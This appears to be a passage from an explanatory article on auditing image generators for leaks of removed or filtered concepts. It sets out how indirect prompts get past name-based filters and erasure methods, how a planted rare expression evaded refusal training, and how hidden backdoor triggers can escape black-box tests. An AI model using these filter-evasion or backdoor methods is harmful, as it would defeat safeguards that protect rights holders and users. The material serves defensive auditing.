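| 1 | 50 | 5.8% |

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of AI agents, reports two upper bounds on the success rate after 141 trials without a success. Treating the trials as independent gave a bound of 2.7%, while counting only the nine distinct configurations among them gave 30%.

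The auditor can also take ρ from other data that contain positive results. *What does soil-transmitted helminth elimination look like?*, a survey of Japanese children for intestinal worms, used a correlation of 0.00068 from earlier stool tests. With about 102 children in each of five prefectures, this gave a design effect of only 1.07.

Images from one prompt resemble each other far more than children from one prefecture do. The results for Stable Diffusion allow a rough estimate of this correlation, ρ. If p is the overall leak rate, the chance that the next image from the same prompt leaks after one clean image is p(1 − ρ). For ESD, that chance was 7% and p was 12.75%, so ρ was about 1 − 7/12.75, or 0.45. The same calculation gives about 0.12, 0.31 and 0.67 for three similar methods.

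A value of 0.5 is therefore plausible, though not especially cautious. The estimates come from an open model without a company's filters, and a filter that blocks certain prompts every time would tend to raise ρ. The auditor could get a more relevant estimate from a similar concept that the same service sometimes produces, but the two concepts may have different values of ρ. The safest headline figure is 5.8% because it doesn't depend on ρ.

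A large clustered sample can mislead, as it did in Norway's testing for chronic wasting disease, a brain disease of deer. *Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* (Ricci, Allende and colleagues, 2017) reports that Norway tested 2,163 animals between 2004 and 2015 and found no cases. The rule of three would have put the infection rate below 0.14%. In 2016 Norway found five cases, three in wild reindeer and two in moose. The earlier sample included only ten wild reindeer and 130 moose, none from the affected areas. Another 792 animals were semidomesticated reindeer from a single slaughter season in two municipalities. Testing more animals from the same herds would not have made the sample less clustered or more representative.

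### Many prompts once or a few prompts often

At the Nano Banana 2.1 price, 3,000 images cost about $101. The table compares five ways to spend that money, assuming that none of the images shows the concept.

| Prompts × images per prompt | Bound on the leakage rate, any ρ | Bound on the leakage rate, ρ = 0.5 | Bound on the leak probability of every tested prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 95% |
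| 300 × 10 | 0.99% | 0.55% | 26% |
| 50 × 60 | 5.8% | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 × 300 | 26% | 14% | 0.99% |
| 1 × 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 0.10% |

A claim about the average across prompts is best tested with one image per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different measurement on language models. With T responses in total and m per prompt, the variance of the estimate is (m × variance between prompts + variance within prompts)/T. For a fixed T, this is smallest when m is 1, provided the variance between prompts is above zero.

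Health survey designers accept clustering because sending examiners to more towns is expensive and people in the same town are only slightly alike. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* planned for within-cluster correlations of 0.005 to 0.036. Images from the same prompt are usually much more strongly correlated, and a new prompt costs an auditor no more than a repeated one.

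But writing and checking prompts can cost money. If each prompt costs c₁ and each image costs c₂, the total cost of reaching a given bound is lowest at about √((c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ) images per prompt. With $1 per prompt, 3.36 cents per image and ρ = 0.5, that is five or six images, which costs about a third less than using one image per prompt.

The auditor may also run out of prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) studied this problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to use every question first and then use the rest of the budget to vary the wording. At larger budgets, this plan had half the error of one that varied only the questions.

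New prompts can also largely repeat earlier ones. An auditor who fills 50 templates with different subjects to make 3,000 prompts may have little more than 50 independent observations. MGSM, a math test, contains the same questions in many languages, and Miller found that accounting for this clustering nearly doubled the standard error. If the auditor drew the templates at random and then filled them in, a cautious bound should use the number of templates as the sample size.

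A worst-case claim requires repeating each prompt. To claim that none of 50 listed prompts leaks more than 1% of the time, the auditor needs 299 clean images from each, or 14,950 images in total, which cost about $502. The result applies only to those 50 prompts.

Some audits need a compromise between drawing new prompts and repeating the same ones. For chronic wasting disease, Ricci and colleagues propose choosing areas at random and then testing animals within each area. An image auditor could similarly draw 100 prompts at random and generate 30 images from each. If all 3,000 images are clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 3.1% of prompts in the population leak at least 10% of the time. This is more useful than a bound on the average leak rate for someone worried about prompts that reliably produce the painter's style.

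### From a small rate to a likely leak

A user who doesn't get the painter's style can try again. A prompt with leak probability q produces the concept at least once in t tries with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ. If q is 0.1%, that probability is 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after 2,995. The first 1,000 tries cost about $34.

That last number is also how many clean images an auditor needs to bound the prompt's leak probability at 0.1%. After n clean images from one prompt, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a leak in the next t tries is 1 − 0.05^(t/n). If a user tries as often as the auditor did, the bound is 95%, which gives almost no assurance. To show with 95% confidence that 1,000 tries have at most a 5% chance of producing the style, the auditor would need about 58,400 clean images from the prompt, which would cost about $1,960.

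*Beyond Memorization* (2025) applies this reasoning to image models that closely imitate their training data. Let α be the share of the training distribution that contains some copyrighted content or a person's likeness, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to any set of images. The chance that at least one of N samples contains the content is at least 1 − (1 − α + δ)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows if α is larger than δ. The result does not guarantee a leak if the developer has changed the model enough to make δ at least as large as α, as happens when the concept is removed completely.

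The effect of repeating prompts depends on how concentrated the leaks are among them. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured the chance of at least one leak in k tries for language models trained to forget facts about fictional authors. With a method called PMC, the average chance was 1.0% for one try and 14.9% for 128. If every question had leaked 1% of the time, 128 tries would have produced a leak for 72% of the questions. Most of the leakage must therefore have come from a few questions, which an auditor testing only a short list could easily have missed.

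Repeated prompts also produce correct answers by luck. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested a model trained from scratch without the facts it was supposed to forget. It still "leaked" on 16.9% of single tries, and 62.2% of the time within 128 tries. An accidental imitation of the painter's style still counts as a leak, but one that took several thousand tries to find is weaker evidence that the model's weights hold the style. To judge how much weaker, the auditor would need to know how often a model that never saw the painter's work produces something similar.

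A service's customers together make far more requests than any one user. At ten million requests a day, a leakage rate of 0.01% means about 1,000 leaks a day. This calculation holds only if the audited prompts match the requests that customers send. The painter's 300 clean requests put a bound of about 1% on the leakage rate for requests for that style, not for all traffic. If customers send 5,000 such requests a day, and the audit sampled prompts in the same proportions as customers send them, the bound allows up to about 50 imitations a day. To show that all ten million requests together produce no more than one leak a day on average, an auditor would need about 30 million clean requests, which is three days of the service's traffic and would cost about $1 million.

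## Choosing prompts when the ways of asking are unlimited

Each bound so far applies only to the population of prompts the auditor sampled, and the auditor has to choose that population. Suppose a service never returns the painter's style when the prompt names the painter, because a filter catches the name, but returns it for 5% of prompts that describe the style without the name. One auditor draws 300 prompts from a population in which every prompt uses the name, finds nothing, and correctly reports a rate below 1% for that population. Another draws 300 from a population split evenly between names and descriptions, where the rate is 2.5%, and will almost certainly find the style at least once.

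### Why no population is neutral

Treating all possible prompts as equally likely might avoid the choice, but nearly all of those prompts are gibberish. A uniform draw is possible in principle because OpenAI's limit of 32,000 characters makes the number of prompts finite. But even with only 26 letters and a space, that number has about 45,800 digits, and about 96% of the prompts are the maximum length. An auditor who got 3,000 clean pictures from a uniform draw would know only that the service rarely produces the painter's style when given gibberish.

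Counting meanings instead of strings doesn't help, because the weights then depend on how the auditor divides up the meanings, and nothing about the service makes one division more correct than another. If the auditor lists two ways to ask, "by name" and "by description", naming gets half the weight. Splitting descriptions into three kinds reduces that to a quarter.

The auditor must weight prompts according to the question. The prompts should resemble those of ordinary customers if the claim is about what such customers see, or come from people trying to get the style if the claim is about determined users. A worst-case claim has no weights and requires a search instead of a sample. The auditor should publish both the prompts and the procedure that produced them, so that someone else can draw a fresh sample from the same population.

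### Real requests, benchmarks and paraphrases

For a claim about customers, the ideal population is the prompts they actually send. The provider holds the logs of these prompts, and outsiders rarely see them. Even an auditor with access would have trouble finding the relevant requests. If 5,000 of a service's ten million daily requests ask for the painter's style, a random sample of 3,000 will contain one or two on average. Searching the logs for the painter's name is quicker, but finds only the customers who used it. Logs also reflect the filters running when people wrote their prompts, since customers who kept meeting refusals may have given up or changed their wording. And logs can't include wordings that someone publishes later.

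A published benchmark takes little effort to use, and other people can repeat the test. But researchers often choose the prompts because some model did badly on them. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, studied stereotypes that appear in pictures when the prompt doesn't specify a detail such as race or gender. They began with 4,705 candidate scenes and kept the 1,831 for which Qwen-Image, an open image model, leaned toward the stereotype. They then generated new pictures for 300 of the kept scenes and 300 of the rejected ones. The model leaned toward the stereotype in 61.2% of the kept scenes and 8.7% of the rejected ones. Weighting those figures by group size gives about 29% for all the candidates, less than half the figure for the benchmark. A selected benchmark is a good place to look for an image that shows the concept, but a rate measured on it describes only the selected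 prompts.

In the same study, all four models that Dai and colleagues tested drew a white couple when asked for a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, although the prompt didn't mention race. A concept can likewise appear without being requested, so an auditor interested in accidental leaks has to include not only deliberate attempts but also prompts that don't aim at the concept.

A language model can write thousands of paraphrases in minutes, but it may not be able to put a concept into words accurately. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. They checked both against a list of each poster's details. The drawings failed about 6% of the checks and the written descriptions 45%, mostly because ChatGPT-5 invented details or got them wrong. An auditor who relies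 on such a description may ask for something slightly different from the concept, get a harmless picture and count it as evidence of absence. Language models also decline some writing tasks and tend to reuse their own phrases.

### The Sony AI test

*Direct prompts* name a concept, and *indirect prompts* describe it without naming it. The largest comparison of the two is Sony AI's *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, March 2026). The researchers sent both kinds to 14 image models, of which eleven were commercial services and three were open models that they ran on their own machines.

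The prompts covered 201 entities: celebrities, superheroes and villains, cartoon and manga characters, video game characters, and company logos. Each entity had three direct prompts, one plain and two with a description added, and six indirect prompts: two lists of keywords, two descriptions of about 30 words and two of about 60. That made 603 direct and 1,206 indirect prompts, or 1,809 in all. The researchers generated two images per prompt unless the service refused the first request. They then used a vision-language model (a program that answers questions about pictures) to check whether each image contained recognizable intellectual property.

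Their "IP occurrence rate" keeps refusals in the denominator, so it corresponds to the leakage rate used here.

| Model | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (open) | 0% | 34% |
| PixArt-Sigma (open) | 0% | 35% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open) | 0% | 44% |
| Stable Image Ultra | 1% | 38% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1% | 41% |
| Stable Image Core | 1% | 42% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
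| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |

Averaged over the 14 models, direct prompts produced recognizable IP about 50% of the time and indirect prompts 27–28% of the time. The models refused 7–8% of indirect prompts, and their overall refusal rate of 12% implies that they refused roughly a fifth of direct ones.

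These averages depend on Sony's decision to make a third of the prompts direct. The same results would give an average occurrence rate of about 48% if customers named what they wanted 90% of the time, and about 30% if they did so 10% of the time.

Direct prompts alone would badly mislead an auditor about the three services that refused most. Runway's Gen-4 Image and the two Amazon models refused about 80% of direct prompts, and nearly all of those that weren't about logos. An auditor who sent Gen-4 Image only the benchmark's 114 direct prompts about superheroes and villains, and saw it refuse every one, could treat them as independent draws and report a leakage rate below 2.6%. But when the prompts described the same characters without naming them, Gen-4 Image produced recognizable IP for 38% of the keyword lists and 43% of the longer descriptions.

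For these three services, the leaks from direct prompts were mostly logos, while indirect prompts also produced many characters. But the two kinds of prompts had similar overall occurrence rates, so an auditor who compared only those rates might conclude that naming the concept made no difference.

For a service that rarely refuses, testing only direct prompts overstates how often users who never name the IP will get it. Services that refused fewer than about 15% of direct prompts produced IP far more often when the prompt named it.

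Indirect prompts also differ from one another. Titan Image G2 refused 29% of the 30-word descriptions and 42% of the 60-word ones. Celebrities appeared for only 7–8% of indirect prompts on average, which Hoag and colleagues attribute partly to generic descriptions. A few dozen words about hair, eyes and jawline fit many actors. Some descriptions were wrong, such as one that gave the dark-haired Wonder Woman golden hair. If a person or character rarely appears in response to such prompts, that is weak evidence that the service can't produce them.

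Several features of the design limit what the rates show. The detector made many errors, and it looked for any recognizable IP regardless of what the prompt requested, so a request for one superhero that returned another still counted. A language model, Llama 3.1-8B, generated the list of entities, so the list probably omits the most obscure ones. The same model wrote the indirect prompts, and the researchers warn that services which use language models as filters may refuse machine-written prompts more often than human-written ones. The results describe the services as they were in March 2026, and providers have since withdrawn some of the models.

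### Concepts that return under another description

Indirect prompts matter even more when a company says it has erased a concept from its model, because many erasure methods work by changing how the model responds to the concept's name. Fuchi and Takagi (2025) introduced a test called EraseEval in *Erasing with Precision* and used it on 11 erasure methods. They used each method to remove 18 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and generated five images per prompt.

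EraseEval gives a score between 0 and 1. For direct prompts, it compares captions of the pictures from the original and edited models, because a model that can no longer depict a particular politician should still generate a picture of a person. For indirect prompts, it compares the pictures themselves. In both cases the score is zero if the concept still appears. The table shows the range of average scores across the 11 methods.

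| Concepts removed | Direct prompts | Indirect prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 objects | 0.49–0.96 | 0.28–0.66 |
| 4 artistic styles | 0.93–0.98 | 0.18–0.58 |
| 4 copyrighted characters and logos | 0.94–0.97 | 0.43–0.69 |
| 4 celebrities | 0.94–0.97 | 0.48–0.75 |

Artistic styles had the largest drop. Every method scored at least 0.93 when the prompt named the artist, but most scored below 0.35 when it didn't. The highest score without the name was 0.58, from a method that had damaged the model so badly that its images for unrelated prompts scored zero for quality. One model edited to remove Van Gogh's style still used it when the prompt mentioned only the subject of one of his best-known pictures.

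The two columns use different measures, and neither is a leakage rate, so a score of 0.2 doesn't mean that the style came back 80% of the time. An edited model that successfully drops a style will produce a picture that looks different from the original, which lowers the indirect score even though nothing leaked. That can't easily explain the whole drop, because the same measure gave much higher scores for celebrities.

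Fuchi and Takagi used only indirect prompts that had made the unedited model draw the concept. Without that check, a failure to produce the concept might mean only that the prompt was too vague to work on any model. An outside auditor usually has no unedited version of a commercial model, but can try the prompts on another model known to produce the concept and report how many worked there.

EraseEval's indirect prompts were ones that a person or a language model could think of. In a second experiment, Aerni and colleagues studied an expression unknown to the developer. They used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. First they trained Janus-Pro, an open model that produces both text and images, to associate these pictures with an expression so rare that a web search found fewer than ten uses. Then they trained it to refuse requests for feet, using 110 prompts that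 included deliberate misspellings.

The trained models refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of those that used the rare expression. These are averages over three training runs. Two of the three models never refused the rare expression, so the third refused it about 72% of the time. All three could still draw feet when the researchers forced them to produce an image.

The researchers planted the association themselves, so we can't infer from the experiment how often such gaps occur in commercial models. It does show that a high refusal rate for the ordinary word is weak evidence about the refusal rate for other words for the same thing.

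### Dividing the population into strata

An auditor who knows that direct and indirect prompts behave differently can test them separately. *Stratified sampling* divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. For the painter's style, the auditor might define ten strata, one for direct prompts and one for indirect prompts in each of five languages, and send 300 requests from each stratum.

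If all 3,000 requests come back clean, the results support several different bounds:

| Claim | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Leakage rate in one stratum, chosen in advance | 0.99% |
| Leakage rate in every stratum, all ten bounds holding together | 1.75% |
| Average rate, if the strata have equal weight | 0.10% |
| Average rate, if one stratum has 40% of the weight | 0.40% |

The second bound is looser because of the Bonferroni correction, which allows each stratum only a 0.5% chance of error. The auditor would need 528 clean requests per stratum to bring all ten bounds down to 1% together. At the Nano Banana 2.1 price, this would raise the cost from $101 to $177.

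The last row shows what happens when the sample doesn't match the weights. Suppose direct prompts in English make up 40% of real requests but only 10% of the sample. In the worst case, all the leaks are in that stratum. Its leak rate could be as high as 0.99%, which would add 0.4 percentage points to the average.

A simple random sample of 3,000 requests would bound the average at 0.1% whatever the strata's weights, but a stratum with 1% of the weight would get only about 30 requests, enough to bound its rate at 9.5%. Stratifying is therefore most useful for uncommon kinds of requests that the auditor suspects will leak. It also means that a single leak would raise the bound for its own stratum to 1.57% and leave the bounds for the other strata unchanged.

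The auditor still has to define the strata before seeing the results and draw prompts at random within each one. Someone who divides the prompts afterward can nearly always find a group with no leaks. Stratification also covers only the kinds of wording that the auditor thought to include. The developer in the feet experiment might have made strata for synonyms, misspellings and foreign words, and none of them would have included the rare expression.

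### Estimating how much is still unseen

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the items that appear exactly once in a random sample to estimate how much of the population the sample missed:

unseen share ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / size of the sample

Suppose the company gives the auditor 3,000 requests for the painter's style, chosen at random from its logs. The auditor sorts them by kind of wording and finds 240 kinds that occur only once. Dividing 240 by 3,000 gives an estimate that about 8% of all such requests use a kind of wording that isn't in the sample.

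To see why, imagine removing one of the 3,000 requests at random. The chance that its kind doesn't occur among the other 2,999 is exactly the share of requests that are the only one of their kind, or 8%. A new request from the same population has almost the same chance of being a kind not yet seen. If another 90 kinds occur exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 6.7% to 9.3% for this chance.

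This matters if the auditor turns the sample into a fixed list and tests only the kinds of wording on it. Even if none of the listed kinds ever leaks, the other 8% of requests might leak every time. An auditor who instead sends each of the 3,000 randomly drawn requests once can use the ordinary zero-failure bound, which already allows for unseen kinds.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. If every distinct string is its own kind, nearly all the requests may be unique, and the estimate approaches 100%. If the only kinds are "direct" and "indirect", it is zero. The auditor should define the kinds in advance and make them narrow enough that prompts of the same kind are likely to get similar results.

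Repeated requests also distort the estimate. If each customer tends to send the same prompt several times, few kinds of prompt will appear only once, and the estimate will be too low. If the company removes duplicates before handing over the data, the estimate will be too high.

The most serious mistake is to apply the estimate to the wrong population. Suppose a language model writes 3,000 prompts by reusing 50 phrasings about 60 times each. No phrasing appears just once, so the estimate of the unseen share is zero. That is a reasonable estimate of how often the language model's next prompt would use a new phrasing, but it gives no information about how often a person's prompt would.

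Even with the right population, a Good–Turing estimate of zero doesn't mean that the sample includes every kind of wording. A kind of wording used in one in 10,000 requests has a 74% chance of being absent from a sample of 3,000. Good–Turing estimates how common the unseen wordings are among ordinary requests, but people trying to get around a filter have reason to choose uncommon ones.

### Requests the auditor may not lawfully send

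For some concepts, the law limits the population of prompts an auditor can choose. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the act of that name, confirms that creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal in the UK even if AI made them. An auditor who found a leak would therefore have created an illegal image.

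The law also deters companies from testing their own models. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from checking whether a model could produce such material, or took a significant legal risk by doing so. The same was true of extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent. As a result, developers could not identify when their safeguards failed.

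The act, which became law on April 29, 2026, lets a government minister change this through regulations that give authorized testers a defense when they investigate whether a technology can produce prohibited material. Under the plan the UK government described to Parliament, authorizations may carry conditions and fees, the minister may suspend or withdraw them, and breaking the conditions may be a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect. An independent auditor is protected only if the regulations are in force and an authorization covers the test.

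Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a separate offense, for England and Wales, of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images. The section had not come into force by August 2026. It provides defenses for people preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. Those defenses apply to the tool offense and don't by themselves cover images that a test of an ordinary service might produce.

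Requesting an intimate image of an adult can itself be a crime. In the UK, it has been an offense since February 6, 2026 to create such an image without the person's consent, or to ask for one to be created, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*. An auditor therefore can't assume that a test is lawful just because the service will probably refuse. Tests with consenting volunteers may be possible, but a model that wasn't trained on a volunteer's face would normally need an uploaded photograph, and the results wouldn't show how it handles a celebrity whose face was in its training data.

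Keeping evidence can also carry legal risk. The law firm PCB Byrne's guide *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that possessing certain kinds of pornographic images became an offense on November 6, 2026, including AI-generated images that a reasonable person would think showed real people. Having a legitimate reason is a defense, but the person charged has to prove it. Before sending the first request, an auditor testing a service for explicit images should get legal advice on what to store.

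The stated population has to exclude prompts that the auditor can't send, and the report should say so. If the population included them, they made up 2% of it, and 299 requests from the rest didn't produce the concept, the rate for the whole population could still be about 3%, because every untested request might produce it.

The auditor also cannot fill the gap with results for a similar but lawful concept, because a service may have a separate filter for each kind of content. In the Sony AI test, the three services that refused most turned down only 1–2% of prompts for logos, compared with roughly 30–70% for the other categories. A test that found no adult nudity would therefore not bound the rate for child abuse images. Bounding that rate requires a test by someone with legal authority to run it, who can publish the number of requests, how they were chosen and how many produced such images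 without releasing the prompts or the pictures.

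## What a search that finds nothing shows

A company may promise that no prompt on a stated list will ever produce the painter's style, which is a stronger claim than a low average. A single prompt that produces the style refutes this worst-case claim, so auditors usually test it by searching for one. If they find none, how strongly that suggests none exists depends on how much of the list they covered and how well they searched.

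### One leaking prompt in a long list

Suppose a list has N prompts, each of which always gives the same result, and exactly one of them returns the style. An auditor picks B different prompts at random and sends each once. The auditor misses the leaking prompt with probability 1 − B/N, which is about 94% for 256 requests from a list of 4,096 prompts.

The auditor has to send 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of finding the leak. Testing an average takes far fewer requests, since 299 clean requests bound the average at 1% however long the list is.

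To be certain that nothing leaks, the auditor has to send every prompt. If one prompt is unsent and all the results so far are clean, the service might never leak, or it might leak only on that prompt. The auditor can't tell which from the results, even if they chose each prompt in light of the earlier replies. Feng and Stiller (2026) prove this in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* for any method that uses only whether each prompt leaked. An auditor who wants to stop early needs other knowledge, such as how the model works or a reason to think that similar prompts behave alike.

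The search is harder when images are generated randomly, because even the bad prompt can return a clean image. If one prompt in a list of N leaks the concept with probability q per image, one image from each of B randomly chosen prompts reveals the leak with probability qB/N. Going through the whole list once reveals it with probability q. At the Nano Banana 2.1 price, one image from each of 4,096 prompts costs about $138. Bounding every prompt's leak probability at 1% requires 299 clean images per prompt, which would cost about $41,000.

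Small changes of wording can greatly change how often a model produces a given output, so a lone leaking prompt among thousands of similar ones is plausible. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The model Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one of the original requests about once in a million tries, but to one paraphrase of that request 19% of the time.

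### A list checked from end to end

Feng and Stiller measured how much partial audits miss by using lists short enough to check completely. They trained language models, not image generators, to memorize invented 16-character secrets, each tied to a project name, and then to refuse requests for them. They used two sizes of the Qwen3 model, three levels of refusal training and eight secrets, for a total of 48 cases.

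The 4,096 prompts for each case covered every combination of eight role-playing frames, eight kinds of request, eight output formats and eight kinds of contextual pressure. The models always output the most likely next word, so the answers did not depend on chance. A program then searched each answer for the secret.

In 30 of the 48 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. No prompt did so in the other 18 cases, or in 16 control cases with models that had never been exposed to the secrets. In the 30 cases, between one and 722 prompts revealed the secret. Thirteen of these cases had seven or fewer such prompts, and four had only one.

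An auditor who sent 256 of the 4,096 prompts, chosen at random, would on average miss every leak in 41% of the 30 leaking cases. That is about 12 cases, nearly all among the 13 with the fewest leaking prompts. The average share missed rises to 62% with 64 prompts and 81% with 16.

| Leaking prompts among 4,096 | Chance that 256 random prompts miss them all | Random prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
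|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 64% | 1,426 |
| 20 | 27% | 569 |
| 46 | 5% | 257 |

The last row also shows that after 256 clean results, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts (1.1%) leak. That bound is correct, but 20 of the 30 leaking cases had 46 or fewer leaking prompts.

Feng and Stiller also ran the complete check with prompts in batches of eight, and 31 cases leaked, compared with 30 when prompts were run singly. The batched and single runs disagreed on 342 prompts, which is 0.17% of the 196,608 tested but 13% of those that leaked in either run. The extra case had only one leaking prompt. When the researchers repeated the single run in the same order, they got the same output for every prompt.

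The two kinds of run used different software paths as well as different batch sizes, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the disagreements. Either way, even a complete check of a model with no deliberate randomness applies only to how the model ran during the check. An API customer normally can't see how the provider groups requests on its servers.

### Proving absence from the model itself

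Nobody can send every prompt that an image API accepts, but someone with the model's full description might try to prove that no prompt causes a leak. Feng and Stiller analyzed how hard this is for a computer given the model, the set of allowed prompts and the program that recognizes a leak.

A witness is easy to check by running the model on that prompt with the same random choices, but deciding whether any witness exists is *NP-complete*. NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling and routing puzzles, have solutions that are quick to check, but no known method always solves them quickly. The proof uses a model that treats its prompt as a series of true-or-false answers and outputs a secret only if they satisfy a given logical formula. A fast method for deciding whether an arbitrary model leaks would therefore also quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution, which is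 known to be a hard problem.

Certifying that no witness exists is hard in the same way, with an added difficulty. A witness is a short proof that a model leaks. No method can give an equally short and easily checked proof of absence for every model that never leaks, unless NP and co-NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same. A company therefore can't count on being able to give a regulator a short proof that its model never leaks.

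Certification is even harder when outputs are random and the claim is that no prompt leaks more than, say, 1% of the time. The computer then has to account for every prompt and also calculate what share of the random choices leads to a leak.

These results are about the hardest models in a broad class, and some restricted designs are easier to certify:

- If all the randomness is one final draw from a table of probabilities, the computer can read a given prompt's leak probability from the table. It still has to deal with all the prompts.
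- In some simplified language models, the early layers combine only neighboring words and a single final step combines information from the whole prompt. If the output isn't random, a computer can certify such a model without trying every prompt. With two layers that each look across the whole prompt, the problem becomes hard again.
- If a filter replaces every output that the leak-recognizing program flags, no flagged output can get out, whatever the prompt.

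Feng and Stiller did not analyze image generators. The shortcut for a single final draw doesn't apply to a diffusion model, because its random noise enters at the start and affects every later step. The output filter is the most promising option for an image service. If the service runs a detector on every finished picture and withholds those it flags, no prompt can get a flagged picture through. This guarantee covers only what the detector recognizes, and an outsider can't confirm that the filter is always on.

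### Directed search

One objection to these results is that skilled auditors follow up whatever looks promising instead of searching at random, so they should find leaks sooner.

Feng and Stiller tested a simple version of this idea on the 30 leaking cases. Their rule favored prompts that shared components with prompts that had already leaked. After 256 prompts, it had typically found 28% of a case's leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random selection. But it found no leaks in 43% of the cases, compared with 41% for random selection. Until the first leak, every reply is "clean", so the rule has almost no information for choosing the next prompt. This kind of directed search can help a company that already knows of one leak find the rest, but it doesn't make a clean result more convincing.

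A search can do better if it gets hints before its first success. In another experiment, the researchers scored each reply by how much of the secret it contained and built new prompts from those whose replies scored best. An image auditor can do something similar if a detector scores how close each picture comes to the painter's style, but a refusal gives no such hint.

Even with hints, the search failed to recover the secret within 256 queries in 15 of the 30 attempted cases that also had a complete single-prompt check. In ten of those 15, at least one of the 4,096 listed prompts produced the secret. The search also recovered one secret that the complete check had missed, possibly because it used prompts from outside the list or because it ran them in batches.

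The power of a search also varies between models. A second search, in which a language model wrote the prompts, recovered about 5% of the secrets from the smaller Qwen3 model and 47% from the larger one within 128 queries. The complete check found leaks in 7 of 24 cases for the smaller model and 23 of 24 for the larger. The two experiments didn't use exactly the same secrets, but the search seems to have missed most of the leaks in the smaller model and about half of those in the larger. An auditor who had measured the search's success only on the larger model would have been too confident that a failed search of the smaller one meant there was no leak.

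*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a limit on any search for prompts that trigger a bad output. If a share ε of prompts are triggers, scattered so that clean replies give no clue to where they are, then m queries find one with probability at most mε, even if the searcher chooses each query based on earlier replies. For example, if one prompt in 10,000 is a trigger, 300 queries will find one at most 3% of the time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is also possible to build a model with a trigger that no practical black-box test would find, but that anyone with the right key could set off every time.

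Most leaks are probably less well hidden. In the Sony AI test, they depended strongly on whether the prompt named the character, and an auditor who knows such patterns can search better than chance. But the less accurate that knowledge is, the less a failed search shows. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimized search can miss a behavior by looking in the wrong place or by stopping at a poor solution. It can also find examples so rare that no user would ever encounter them.

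### What a failed search is worth

The zero-failure formula applies only to random draws from a stated population, so an auditor can't use it on the results of a directed search. Three thousand clean replies to prompts that a search program chose don't show that the leakage rate is below 0.1%.

If the auditor knows how often the search succeeds when there is something to find, a failure does change the odds. The search with hints recovered the secret in 14 of the 24 cases in which the complete single-prompt check found a leak. It failed in the other ten, a miss rate of 0.417. Suppose it would do equally well on another model, and the auditor starts with even odds that the model leaks. A failed search then lowers the probability of a leak from 50% to 29%:

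0.5 × 0.417 / (0.5 × 0.417 + 0.5) = 0.29

An auditor who starts at 80% ends at about 63%. In either case, the failure is weak evidence.

The search's success rate is hard to estimate for a commercial image service, because the auditor can't add a style to the model and see whether the search finds it. The auditor could try the search on an artist whose style the service is known to produce, or on an open model. Neither test would include the filters the company built for this painter, so the search may succeed less often on this painter's style.

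Without such an estimate, the auditor can still usefully bound the chance that the search itself succeeds. If the auditor runs the whole search 59 times, each from a fresh random start, and every run fails, the chance that another run will succeed is at most 5% at 95% confidence. With 256 images per run, the 59 runs cost about $507. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) interprets automated software tests in the same way. When such a test finds no flaw, it measures the remaining risk from an attacker with a similar tool and similar resources. The painter would learn how likely a hobbyist with the same search program is to succeed, but not what someone with a better method could do.

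### Directed sampling that still gives a rate

An auditor can concentrate on suspicious prompts and still estimate a leakage rate if they choose prompts at random with known probabilities and correct for those probabilities afterward. This method, called *importance sampling*, weights each leak by its prompt's frequency in the population divided by the auditor's probability of choosing that prompt.

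Suppose suspicious prompts make up 1% of the population, and the auditor draws half of 3,000 requests from them. A leak from a suspicious prompt counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 leaks, and a leak from any other prompt counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the suspicious prompts leak 30 times and the others never do, the estimated leakage rate is 30 × 0.02/3,000, or 0.02%. At that rate, an ordinary random sample of the same size would have a 55% chance of finding no leaks.

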